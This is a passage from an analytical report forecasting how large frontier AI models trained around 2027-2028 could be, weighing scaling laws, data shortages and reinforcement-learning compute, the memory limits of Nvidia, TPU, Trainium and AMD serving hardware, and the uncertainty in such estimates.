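| Abnar and colleagues' formula | 1e21 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 1e20 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 1e21 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 1e22 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Nesov's factors are about right for the smallest budgets, but in both sets of results the factors shrink as compute grows. If Ludziejewski and colleagues' factors kept falling at the same rate, they would disappear at around 1e24 FLOP, a budget thousands of times smaller than those that matter here. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes the same decline, but it uses the same data.

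There are also reasons to doubt the smaller factors. Abnar and colleagues' formula explained 99% of the variation in the runs used to fit it, but only 68% in a separate set where 98% of the experts were inactive. Their written summary also seems to contradict the formula, since it reports that adding inactive experts lowers the best number of active parameters faster at larger budgets. And the number of experts isn't quite the total-to-active ratio, because all tokens share some parts of the model, so a ratio of 8 requires more than 8 experts.

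120 and 240 are probably too high for a very large run. No published experiment comes close to settling this, because Abnar and colleagues' largest budget was 1e21 FLOP.

### 6e27 FLOP at different ratios

Nesov expects the largest training run of 2027 to use about 6e27 FLOP. That is between the earlier estimates of 3.5e27 FLOP for a 100-day run on all of Abilene and 8.0e27 FLOP for one on a third of OpenAI's fleet. The table shows the results of applying the square-root formula to this budget, first with the four ratios above and then with Llama 3's ratio of 40 multiplied by 1.8 and by 2.1. Those two factors come from Abnar and colleagues' formula at 1e21 FLOP.

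| Tokens per active parameter | Kind of model | Active parameters | Tokens | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Dense | 7.1 trillion | 141 trillion | 7.1 trillion |
| 40 | Dense | 5.0 trillion | 200 trillion | 5.0 trillion |
| 120 | Total-to-active ratio of 8 | 2.9 trillion | 346 trillion | 23 trillion |
| 240 | Total-to-active ratio of 30 | 2.0 trillion | 490 trillion | 61 trillion |
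| 72 | Total-to-active ratio of 8 | 3.7 trillion | 268 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 84 | Total-to-active ratio of 30 | 3.5 trillion | 290 trillion | 104 trillion |

The estimates of active parameters differ by a factor of 3.5, while the estimates of total parameters differ by a factor of about 20. Most of the spread in totals comes from the assumed ratio of total to active parameters, which compute does not determine. A forecast of "a 60-trillion-parameter model" is therefore not very informative unless it includes the number of active parameters.

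A developer could exceed these sizes by training on fewer tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 1.7 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 6e27 FLOP could train a dense model of about 24 trillion parameters, but it would be worse than a smaller model trained on more text with the same computation. The formula with a compute-optimal ratio gives the largest model worth training if the developer only wants the lowest prediction error.

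### When the text runs out

At 120 tokens per parameter, the run needs about 350 trillion tokens. Nesov assumes that a developer has at most 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text and the rest other data such as images and video. The run therefore needs about 1.75 times that maximum.

The developer can go through the same data more than once, or train a larger model on less data. Nesov divides the shortfall equally between the two by taking its square root. Since √1.75 is about 1.32, the model grows from 2.9 to 3.8 trillion active parameters, and the run goes through the 200 trillion tokens 1.32 times. The training compute is still 6 × 3.8 trillion × 264 trillion, or 6e27 FLOP. With a total-to-active ratio of 8, the model has about 30 trillion total parameters.

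For this budget, the rule can't be badly wrong, because any way of dividing the shortfall gives a model with between 2.9 trillion and 5.0 trillion active parameters. The model would stay at 2.9 trillion if the developer made up the whole shortfall by repeating data, and would have 5.0 trillion if the developer repeated none.

Under Nesov's rule, however, a data shortage makes errors in compute more serious. Without a shortage, the best size grows with the square root of compute. The rule multiplies that size by a factor that grows with the fourth root of compute, so size grows with compute to the power of three quarters. A fourfold error in compute therefore causes a 2.8-fold error in size. Errors in the ratio of tokens to parameters matter less, since doubling the ratio reduces the size by only 16%, compared with 29% when data is plentiful.

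### Testing the equal split

Under a 2023 scaling law by Muennighoff and colleagues, each pass over the same text adds less than the one before, until further passes add almost nothing. The law predicts that error will level off, but *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that error began to rise after too many repetitions. The model overfits, meaning that it starts to fit details of the repeated text that don't help it with new text.

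Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for this to the Chinchilla formula. In their law, the penalty grows with the number of repetitions and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of different text grows. They used the law to choose a model size and number of passes for three small budgets, then trained the models. For comparison, they trained the models that the ordinary Chinchilla formula recommends if repeated text counts as fresh. Applying Nesov's rule to those Chinchilla models gives the fourth column:

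| Different tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Chinchilla formula | Equal split | Lovelace and colleagues' law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5e18 | 280 million parameters, 12 passes | 970 million, 3.5 passes | 700 million, 5 passes |
| 500 million | 1e19 | 390 million, 8 passes | 1.1 billion, 2.8 passes | 700 million, 5 passes |
| 500 million | 2e19 | 700 million, 10 passes | 2.2 billion, 3.2 passes | 2.2 billion, 3 passes |

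In all three cases, the larger model with fewer passes did better than the Chinchilla choice. This supports Nesov's view that models should be larger when data is scarce. The equal split gives a model that matches the recommended size in one case and is too large in the other two, though nobody trained the equal-split models for those two.

Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite, training smaller models for more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the earlier law, which Muennighoff's team had taken from experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues. With those constants, the law explained only 71% of the variation in the team's own single-pass runs. When the constants are refitted to those runs, the law explains 99% of the variation, and it also implies training larger models for fewer passes.

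The training method can change the answer as much as the choice of law. Weight decay pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, which limits overfitting. When Lovelace and colleagues made it ten times stronger than usual, the penalty for repetition fell by about 70%. For 250 million tokens and 1e19 FLOP, their law then gave one billion parameters and six passes over the data, instead of three billion parameters and two passes, and the smaller model did clearly better. A developer that trains this way would need to enlarge its model less than the equal split suggests.

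None of these tests resembles Nesov's case. The models that Lovelace and colleagues recommended based on their law had more parameters than unique training tokens, while Nesov's would have about 50 tokens per active parameter. Under the simplest version of the law, the overfitting penalty in his case would be negligible, so the developer could just repeat the data. But the best-fitting version gives a penalty nearly 30 times as large. All their models were also dense, so the results can't show whether overfitting in a mixture-of-experts model depends on its active or total parameters.

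*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) proposes a different formula that also separates the amount of unique data from the total a model sees. In this formula, each amount of unique data has a best model size, and larger models do worse even with unlimited compute. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) also cites experiments in which the best number of passes depended on model size. An equal split that ignores model size is therefore at best a rough approximation. It is reasonable for a shortfall of 1.75 but much riskier for a shortfall of 10 or 15, where Nesov's rule gives a model three or four times larger.

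### Objections to the ratios

One critic of Nesov's estimates argues that he should use Farseer, a newer scaling law in which the best ratio of tokens to parameters keeps rising with compute. Nesov replies that Farseer's experiments stopped at about 3e21 FLOP, so using it also requires a long extrapolation. He prefers to take the measured ratio from the largest experiment he can find and assume it stays roughly constant.

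The critic then examined Farseer's published data. Chinchilla's formula explains more than 99% of the variation, but its remaining errors are systematic, going in the same direction at both ends of the range. This is a serious objection, because a formula that is already off at the edge of its data is likely to be further off beyond it. But it doesn't show that Farseer is right, since Bryant and Liu's formula predicted the largest runs in the Farseer data better than Farseer's own formula did. If the best ratio for Nesov's model turned out to be 240 instead of 120, its active parameters would fall from 3.8 to 3.2 trillion.

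The same critic points out that a token of code reduces prediction error only about half as much as a token of ordinary language. By that estimate, a model trained only on code would need about twice as many tokens per parameter, and a model trained on a mixture would fall in between. Developers have put more code into their training data as coding has become a main use of their products, so ratios measured on general web text may be too low. The effect on model size is again modest, since the higher ratio would reduce the number of parameters by at most a factor of 1.4 for the same amount of computation.

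The disagreement over the total-to-active ratio has larger consequences. With unlimited data and memory, adding inactive parameters seems to help indefinitely. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) repeated Abnar and colleagues' analysis on new models with up to 79 billion total parameters and found the same trends. Error kept falling up to the highest ratio in its data, about 67. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which draws on 446 experiments, also finds that the best share of active parameters shrinks as models get larger. The critic therefore expected ratios much higher than 8, and some Chinese models already have them.

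Nesov answers that those developers face a different problem, because their hardware limits a model to about one trillion total parameters and they lack the compute to make more of them active. With more compute, a model of the same total size would be better with more active parameters. Ludziejewski and colleagues' results are consistent with this: for a model that has to fit in 80 gigabytes of memory, the best number of experts falls from at least 32 at 1e21 FLOP to 8 at 1e23 and one (a dense model) at 1e24. Nesov adds that high ratios of total to active parameters require more text, so they help less when text is scarce. The critic found this largely convincing for the biggest models, but noted that developers may have much more data than outsiders think, including code collected from their users.

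The cluster can also limit the ratio. Sarkar and colleagues estimated how efficiently different designs would run on four servers of Nvidia B200 GPUs over five days. Above a ratio of about 25, the chips would lose so much time to moving data and other overheads that they would not finish the planned computation. The best design for that cluster therefore had a lower ratio than the formula alone gives. A forecaster should choose the ratio based on the hardware, including the memory available for serving the model, before calculating the total parameters.

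### Smaller models trained for longer

A developer that serves a model to millions of people pays for every token the model processes. Serving needs only the forward pass, which takes 2 operations per active parameter, so Ludziejewski and colleagues count a model's lifetime compute as:

lifetime compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens + 2 × active parameters × served tokens

Once a model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, serving it has taken as much compute as training it. For the model with 2.9 trillion active parameters and 346 trillion training tokens, that is about 1,000 trillion tokens.

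A smaller model is cheaper to serve for as long as it is in use. Suppose the developer halves that model to 1.4 trillion active parameters and doubles the training text. The run still takes 6e27 FLOP, but each served token costs half as much. The prediction error is somewhat higher than at the optimal size. Small departures from that size raise the error very little, because the curve of error against model size is nearly flat around its minimum, but larger departures raise it more.

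Halving the model raises the ratio fourfold, to 480 tokens per active parameter, the highest value Epoch AI found among recent open models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models far above 20 tokens per parameter as deliberately overtrained to make them cheap to run. For this reason, Epoch AI assumed 500 tokens per active parameter in its 10-gigawatt training scenario. It also assumed 18 total parameters for each active one, the ratio in DeepSeek-V3. Under these assumptions, 6e27 FLOP supports 1.4 trillion active parameters and 25 trillion in total.

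Overtraining makes the data shortage worse. The halved model would need about 690 trillion tokens, or three and a half passes through Nesov's 200 trillion. Epoch AI's scenario uses 2,000 trillion, ten times Nesov's figure. A developer short of data may therefore have to choose between a model that is cheap to serve and one that makes the best use of the available text.

### Compute spent on reinforcement learning

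Only pretraining compute belongs in the square-root formula. Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters of a pretrained model, so a developer can use any amount of compute on it without making the model larger. Models with fewer active parameters also need less compute to generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning, which gives developers another reason to keep models small.

If half of the 6e27 FLOP went to reinforcement learning, 3e27 would be left for pretraining. At 120 tokens per parameter, the best size would fall from 2.9 to 2.0 trillion active parameters. The smaller run would also need less text, about 245 trillion tokens, so Nesov's rule would enlarge the model only slightly, to 2.3 trillion. The rule would give 3.8 trillion if all 6e27 FLOP went to pretraining.

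## When does memory limit the size of a model?

Training compute limits a model's active parameters, but the chips have to store the inactive ones too. In the examples with 6e27 FLOP, total parameters reached 104 trillion. Training and serving have very different memory requirements, and only those for serving are likely to rule out a model of that size.

### Training has memory to spare

An accelerator keeps its working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of it per parameter:

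| What the chips store | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| The parameter in 16 bits, for calculations | 2 |
| Its gradient | 2 |
| A more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter | 4 |
| Running averages of the gradient and of its square | 8 |

The optimiser, the part of the training software that adjusts the parameters, needs the precise copy because many adjustments are too small to change a parameter stored in 16 bits. It uses the two averages to set the size of each adjustment.

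Each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack has 186 GB of usable HBM, so Abilene's roughly 400,000 GPUs have about 74 million GB. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough for 4.65 quadrillion parameters, about 45 times the largest total parameter count in the examples.

A real run could not use all of this memory for a single copy of the model, because the chips also store intermediate results for the backward pass and data parallelism usually keeps several complete copies. But even one of the 12 groups in Meta's 98,304-GPU test had 8,192 H100s with 80 GB each, enough memory for 41 trillion parameters. A model with 30 trillion total parameters would need about 36 GB200 racks to hold its training state, and Abilene has about 5,600 racks.

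Training can also tolerate spreading a model this widely. Each step processes perhaps 100 million tokens and lasts several seconds, so a few milliseconds of delay hardly matter, and the software can work on one part of the batch while another part moves between racks.

### One token at a time

In training, a model works on a batch of finished text. When it answers a user, it has to produce each token before it can start on the next, so a delay of a few milliseconds recurs with every token.

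Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) divide this work into two phases in *Nvidia*, an analysis of the company's new products. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, and the chips' calculating speed limits how fast it runs. In decode, the model writes the answer token by token, and the chips spend most of their time reading memory. They have to read the model's weights (its parameters) and the KV cache, the numbers the model has saved about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them.

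A single request needs only the active parameters, but the many requests in a busy system together use nearly all of the experts, as does the text in a training batch. Each pass through the model therefore reads almost every weight in memory, and the requests share those reads. They can't share reads of the KV cache this way, because each conversation has its own cache.

The chips that hold a layer also have to exchange results quickly, and links between racks are far slower than NVLink. A scale-up system is a group of chips joined by NVLink or similarly fast links, such as an 8-GPU server or a 72-GPU rack.

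If a model is too large for one system, the developer can split its layers, in order, across a chain of systems. Every token then has to pass through the whole chain. The delays add up, so a model spread over many systems produces output slowly.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. A 100,000-token attempt takes about 21 minutes at 80 tokens per second and 83 minutes at 20. If each round waited for the previous one to finish, a 90-day run would fit about 6,200 rounds at the faster speed and 1,600 at the slower. Training software can overlap rounds by using slightly old copies of the model, but more old copies would be in use at the slower speed. A developer can train a model that is too large for its scale-up systems and then struggle to improve it through reinforcement learning.

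### How large a model can answer at 80 tokens per second?

Nesov's 2026 analysis derives a limit on total parameters by assuming that weights fill half of each system's HBM and the KV cache fills the other half. If weights took up more than half, fewer requests would fit in memory, so each would account for more of the time spent reading the weights. Below half, reading the cache would take up most of the time, and making the model smaller would gain little.

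In a GB200 rack, each HBM stack holds 24 GB and delivers about 1 TB per second. Reading a full stack takes 24 milliseconds, and reading all the HBM in the rack takes the same time because the stacks are read in parallel. Reading the weights takes half that time, 12 milliseconds.

Suppose two racks form a chain. To keep both busy, the software divides the requests into two groups and has one group in each rack at any moment. A rack then reads all of its weights, which takes 12 milliseconds, but only the half of its KV cache that belongs to the group it is working on, which takes 6. Each rack needs 18 milliseconds, so a pass through both takes 36. The general formula is:

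time per pass = time to read a full system × (number of systems + 1) ÷ 2

Nesov sets a target of 80 tokens per second for each request. He also assumes speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If this yields three tokens per pass, each pass can take at most 3 ÷ 80 seconds, or 37.5 milliseconds. A pass would take 36 milliseconds with two GB200 racks, which meets the target, but 48 milliseconds with three, which gives only 62.5 tokens per second.

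The two racks have about 14 TB of HBM each, so half of their combined memory is 14 TB. An FP4 parameter takes half a byte, which gives room for 28 trillion parameters. A rack's exact capacity is slightly less than 14 TB, and Nesov's limit is 27 trillion. He applies the same method to Nvidia's other systems, including the planned Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra, an enlarged version of the Rubin chip. He expects each system to be available in large numbers about a year after its release:

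| System | Year of wide use | HBM per system | Time to read it | Systems in chain | Largest FP4 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 2023 | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| 8 H200s | 2024 | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 2025 | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 2026 | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 2027 | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |
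| Rubin Ultra, Kyber rack | 2028 | 110 TB | 12–13 ms | 4 | 442 trillion |

Serving the weights in FP8 would halve every limit. The calculation also leaves out network delays and computation time, so Nesov expects a model at the limit to generate perhaps 60 tokens per second.

### Speed matters more than capacity

A GB300 rack has 50% more memory than a GB200 rack but a lower limit on model size, because Nesov assumes that the developer fills the memory completely. Both racks read their memory at the same speed, so a full GB300 rack takes longer to read. A developer could instead leave a third of each GB300 rack's memory empty and serve the same 27 trillion parameters as on GB200s.

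If we ignore the rounding to whole systems, his formulas reduce to a simple relation for FP4 models at 80 tokens per second:

largest model in trillions ≈ 0.075 × TB read per second − TB of HBM

Both quantities on the right are for a single system. Faster memory raises the limit directly, while larger memory mostly reduces the number of systems in the chain. Rubin's memory is no larger than the GB300's but almost three times as fast, which explains why its limit is four times as high.

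Rubin's expected memory speed has fallen since Nesov's estimate. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, gave Nvidia's target as 22 TB per second for each GPU, but expected the first shipments to reach about 20 because memory suppliers were struggling. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*, Nvidia has since cut the specification for a whole rack from 1,580 to 1,400 TB per second. At that speed, a full read of a rack's memory takes 14.8 milliseconds instead of 13, and a pass through four racks takes 37. Nesov's limit of 83 trillion still holds, but only by half a millisecond.

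Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud were running these racks by November, and that Nvidia's first production shipments brought in nearly $20 billion in a quarter.

The assumption of three tokens per pass is less secure. Patel and colleagues write that speculative decoding usually adds 1.5 to 2 tokens per pass. If these are in addition to the one token the model would produce anyway, the total is 2.5 to 3, and Nesov's figure is at the top of that range. If 1.5 to 2 is the total, his figure is too high. Two GB200 racks need at least 2.9 tokens per pass to reach 80 tokens per second. With any less, only one rack meets the target, and the limit falls to about 14 trillion parameters. At two tokens per pass, Rubin's limit would fall from 83 trillion to 41 trillion.

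### Why 2024 was the tightest year

To find out when memory was the obstacle, Nesov compares these limits with the largest models that each year's training compute would support. He assumes a total-to-active ratio of 8 until 2027 and 30 for 2028:

| Year | Ratio | Total parameters that compute supports | Memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | 8 | 4.2 trillion | 1.1–1.3 trillion |
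| 2025 | 8 | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | 8 | 10 trillion | 20–27 trillion |
| 2027 | 8 | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2027 | 30 | 96 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 30 | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |

In 2024, developers had enough compute to train a model three to four times too large for their servers. They could train a smaller model on more text, or accept slow and expensive answers from the larger one. GB200 racks then raised the memory limit about twentyfold, while the best model size less than doubled.

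Nesov concludes that pretraining compute becomes the limit in 2028 for developers who want a ratio as high as 30. At a ratio of 8, compute is the tighter limit from 2025 on. In 2026 and 2027, memory still stops developers from adding as many inactive experts as they might like. Nesov estimates that going from a ratio of 8 to 30 helps about as much as doubling the training compute, so the loss is real but not severe.

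The comparison for 2025 is too generous because it assumes that developers could serve their best models on GB200 racks alone. Nesov argues that when chips are scarce, a company has to run its main model on everything it owns, including 8-GPU servers. One critic objected that OpenAI could have left those servers to experiments, image generation and older models, and that it makes more sense to size a model for the hardware about to arrive than for the hardware already installed. Both positions are reasonable, and which is right depends on how well a company can predict demand. A forecaster should at least check what share of a company's fleet the new systems make up before using those systems' memory limit.

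### Spreading the experts over more systems

A large model can also be served without a chain. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters, which take up 0.67 TB at one byte each, slightly more than the memory of an 8-GPU server. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over many servers, a method called expert parallelism, instead of putting some layers in one server and the rest in another.

In a chain of ten racks, a token waits for each rack to read its weights in turn. If every layer is split across all ten racks, they read their shares at the same time, which removes the main term in Nesov's formula. Ten GB200 racks whose weights fill half of the memory would need about 12 milliseconds to read them all, compared with 120 in a chain.

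The network then becomes the problem. Each layer needs one exchange to send tokens to their experts and another to bring the results back, so a model with 100 layers makes 200 exchanges per pass. If each exchange took 0.1 milliseconds between racks, together they would take 20 of the 37.5 milliseconds available. Patel and colleagues describe software that splits the requests into two groups, so that the chips work on one while the other's data is in transit. This keeps the chips busy and lowers the cost per token, but each request still waits for its own data.

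Each token in DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer. DeepSeek restricted those 8 to at most four servers to reduce traffic between servers, at least during pretraining. The traffic per token also grows with a model's width, so a model with 30 times as many active parameters would put more load on the same links.

Nesov acknowledges that developers can serve a model across dozens of systems, and he treats the limits as soft. He argues that developers have an incentive to stay within them, because doubling a model's size makes it somewhat better but might triple the cost of serving it if the larger model no longer fits in a few systems. DeepSeek's success doesn't refute this argument, because DeepSeek-V3 is small by the standards of late 2026. But it does mean that forecasters shouldn't treat 27 or 83 trillion parameters as a hard maximum.

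### Slower or more expensive answers

Nesov chose the target of 80 tokens per second, and the limits are sensitive to it. At 40 tokens per second, a pass can take up to 75 milliseconds, so five GB200 racks can form a chain and the limit rises from 27 to 69 trillion parameters. At that speed, ignoring network delays, four H200 servers could barely have run the 4.2-trillion-parameter model that 2024's compute would have supported. In 2024, the tightest year, memory therefore prevented developers from serving the best model quickly, but a company willing to offer a slow premium model could have served it.

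A developer can also fit a larger model by serving fewer users. If weights fill three quarters of a GB200 rack's memory instead of half, the rack holds about 21 trillion parameters instead of 14 trillion. Reading the full memory still takes 24 milliseconds, but the rack has room for only half as many requests, so each token costs about twice as much.

Long conversations, however, leave less fast memory for the model's weights. Chu and colleagues point out that the KV cache grows in proportion to the length of the text and the number of requests, and that GPU memory alone can no longer hold it for very long contexts. Nvidia has designed a separate storage system for the cache, which helps most between a user's messages or while an agent waits for a tool to finish. During decode, the cache has to be back in fast memory alongside the weights.

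Another way to speed up decode is to keep the experts in SRAM, memory on the processor that is much faster than HBM but takes up far more room per byte. Nvidia, which licensed Groq's technology for $20 billion, plans to pair its GPUs with Groq chips. The GPUs would handle attention and the KV cache, and the Groq chips would run the experts. But each Groq chip has only 500 MB of SRAM, so a rack of 256 holds 128 GB. At one byte per parameter, a model of 10 trillion parameters would need about 80 of these racks. The design can make medium-sized models very fast, but it does little to raise the maximum model size.

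### TPUs, Trainium and AMD

Nesov's table covers only Nvidia's systems, but two of the leading developers rely heavily on other chips. Chu and colleagues note that Google's TPUs already worked in groups larger than a server before the GB200, so memory limited Google less than its competitors in the years when the constraint was tightest. Nesov expects TPU v7 systems to serve models of about 30 trillion total parameters comfortably by early 2027. Their memory could hold far larger models, but data may need several hops to cross a large group of TPUs, so Nesov puts the practical limit well below 100 trillion. Each TPU connects directly only to its neighbours, while a switch connects every GPU in an NVL72 rack to all the others.

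Amazon's Trainium2 systems have about 6 TB of HBM each. If 8-bit weights fill half of that, one system holds 3 trillion parameters. Anthropic used both Trainium2 and TPUs in 2026, so a model designed to run well on all of its chips would have to suit the smaller Trainium2 system. A model run only on TPUs could be several times larger.

AMD's Helios rack has 31 TB of HBM with a bandwidth of 1,670 TB per second, according to Hardwareluxx. Three of these racks would meet Nesov's target and hold about 93 trillion FP4 parameters, slightly more than four Rubin racks would hold.

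### Has Nvidia delayed Kyber?

The 442 trillion figure in Nesov's table depends on a rack that Nvidia has not yet shipped. heise online's *Kyber Rack* reports that Nvidia presented Rubin Ultra in March 2026 with four compute dies and 1 TB of memory in each GPU, and a launch planned for the second half of 2027. A Kyber rack would connect 144 of these GPUs. Nesov assumed somewhat smaller memory stacks than Nvidia had announced, so he estimated 110 TB per rack instead of 147 TB.

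In July 2026, SemiAnalysis said that Kyber had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028. The News' *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* attributes the delay to the midplane, a large circuit board connecting the parts of the rack, which Nvidia could not yet manufacture reliably. SemiAnalysis added that a larger system of eight linked racks would probably also be late or rare. Nvidia had planned to join two racks of the current design as a substitute, but cancelled this after cloud companies objected to the awkward layout. The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* and James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, both relied on SemiAnalysis, so they don't independently confirm the delay.

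Nvidia replied that its "road map is intact" (Asianet Newsable, *NVDA Stock Climbs Over 1%*). Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Quashes Rubin & Kyber Rack Delay Rumors*, took this as proof that the story was false, and recalled that Nvidia had delivered Blackwell chips on time despite similar rumours. But Nvidia's statement could be true even if the Kyber rack is late. In March, Patel and colleagues had listed a version of Rubin Ultra for the existing 72-GPU rack, so Nvidia could launch the chip on schedule without Kyber. Supply-chain sources quoted by Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, also expected no change to the chip schedule. A month later, when Tom's Hardware published *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, Nvidia still had not said whether the delay was real.

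Blackwell's history is less reassuring than Mujtaba suggests, because Blackwell GPUs shipped long before operators trusted the racks with large training runs. The Kyber delay remains unconfirmed, but a forecaster should not count on many Kyber racks in 2028.

Nvidia may also reduce the memory in each rack. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia began considering three cheaper kinds of HBM stack in the third quarter, because of a general memory shortage and because the newest type, HBM4E, might not be ready. It had not made a final choice by August. A month later, Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, reported that Nvidia was moving towards stacks of 8 layers instead of 12.

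The number of stacks is uncertain too. Nvidia has reportedly replaced the four-die GPU with a two-die one. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Reportedly Scaled Back to Dual-Die Design* says that two of the smaller packages would sit together on the board, which would leave the rack's total memory unchanged. But Tom's Hardware reports tests of versions with only 192 or 256 GB, which are the capacities of eight 8-layer stacks. If Kyber held 144 such packages without doubling them up, it would have half as many stacks:

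| Type of stack | GB per stack | Kyber with 16 stacks per GPU | Kyber with 8 stacks per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer HBM4E | 48 | 111 TB | 55 TB |
| 12-layer HBM4 | 36 | 83 TB | 41 TB |
| 8-layer HBM4E | 32 | 74 TB | 37 TB |
| 8-layer HBM4 | 24 | 55 TB | 28 TB |

Thinner stacks lower the limit less than these totals suggest, because they take less time to read. TrendForce expects HBM4 to reach 11 to 12 gigabits per second on each of its 2,048 data pins, so a chip could read an 8-layer stack in about 8 milliseconds. Seven or eight racks could then form a chain, and with 16 stacks per GPU the limit would be 390 to 440 trillion parameters, close to Nesov's figure. The longer chain would add network delays that his formula does not include. Halving the number of stacks lowers the limit more, because it also halves the reading speed. The limit would fall to about 190 to 220 trillion parameters,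 slightly too low for the 240-trillion-parameter model that he expects in 2028.

A delay to Kyber would matter more than a reduction in its size. Developers would have to serve that year's models on 72-GPU racks, which allow 83 trillion parameters with Rubin and roughly 80 to 140 trillion with a two-die Rubin Ultra, depending on the memory. With the same training compute, a model with a ratio of total to active parameters of 30 would not fit. At a ratio of 8, Nesov's rules give a model with about 9.4 trillion active and 75 trillion total parameters, which fits on four Rubin racks. The delay would therefore reduce total parameters by two thirds but raise active parameters from 7.9 trillion to 9.4 trillion.

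## How accurate are the estimates?

Abilene is one of the best-documented AI sites in the world, and its eight buildings have room for about 400,000 Blackwell GPUs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI plans to bring that many online for the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Even a forecaster who trusts that number has to guess how many of the chips will work on one training run, which number format they will use, what utilisation they will reach and how long the run will last. The table gives a low and a high guess for each.

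| Input | Low | High | Effect on training compute | Effect on model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the run | 200,000 | 400,000 | 2× | 1.4× |
| Peak speed per chip | 2.5e15 FLOP/s (BF16) | 5e15 FLOP/s (FP8) | 2× | 1.4× |
| Utilisation | 25% | 45% | 1.8× | 1.3× |
| Length of the run | 60 days | 180 days | 3× | 1.7× |
| All four together | 6.5e26 FLOP | 1.4e28 FLOP | 22× | 4.6× |

At 120 tokens per active parameter, the low case supports a model with 0.95 trillion active parameters, and the high case supports one with 4.4 trillion. If each model has eight times as many total parameters as active ones, the totals are 7.6 trillion and 35 trillion.

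The largest source of uncertainty is the length of the training run, which outsiders rarely know. They can see a data center being built in satellite images, but they can't see when a pretraining run starts or ends. Analysts can often count the chips fairly well, so the uncertainty about chips is mostly about how many the developer will use.

Over longer periods, spending affects the estimates more than any of these inputs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) considers scenarios in which the largest cluster of 2030 costs from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a 33-fold range. In that model, the length of the training run affected the results much less.

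### The worst cases rarely coincide

Multiplying all the low values together probably makes the range too wide. If each of the four inputs has a one-in-twenty chance of being below its low value, and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are below their low values in the same run is one in 160,000.

A better estimate treats the errors as bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The squares of the logarithms then add up:

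combined range = e^√((ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.8)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 4.9

If each range in the table covers 90% of the possibilities, the combined 90% range for compute is about fivefold, from 1.4e27 to 6.7e27 FLOP, which corresponds to 1.4 to 3.0 trillion active parameters. By the same formula, learning the exact length of the run would narrow the compute range from a factor of 4.9 to 3.1, while learning the exact number of chips would narrow it only to 4.2.

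However, the errors are somewhat related. A developer training its next flagship model may give the run both more chips and more time. If those two inputs always rose and fell together, the range would widen to a factor of 7.5. Number format and utilisation tend to partly offset each other, because chips usually reach a smaller share of their peak in FP8 than in BF16. The high case assumes 45% of the FP8 peak, or 2,250 TFLOP/s per GPU, but Nvidia's own record for training DeepSeek-V3 on this generation is 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU. At that speed, the high case falls from 1.4e28 to 1.0e28 FLOP.

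The range doesn't account for mistakes that the forecaster hasn't thought of. For example, the true answer would fall outside it if the forecaster mistook a count of modules for a count of GPUs, or if the developer decided to use the site for something else.

### The choice of ratio widens the range again

So far, the calculation has assumed exactly 120 tokens per active parameter. For mixture-of-experts models, defensible ratios run from about 72, if the need for extra text shrinks in large runs, to 480, if the developer trains a small model for longer to make it cheap to serve. Across this range, the estimated size varies by a factor of 2.6. The likely errors in the four hardware inputs together change it by a factor of 2.2, so better information about chips can't remove the larger uncertainty.

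Combining the extreme values of every input gives a range of 0.47 to 5.7 trillion active parameters. Total parameters then range from under 4 trillion, at a total-to-active ratio of 8, to about 170 trillion, at a ratio of 30. The racks of 2026 don't have enough memory to serve a model at the top of that range at a normal speed, so a forecaster has reason to set a much lower maximum.

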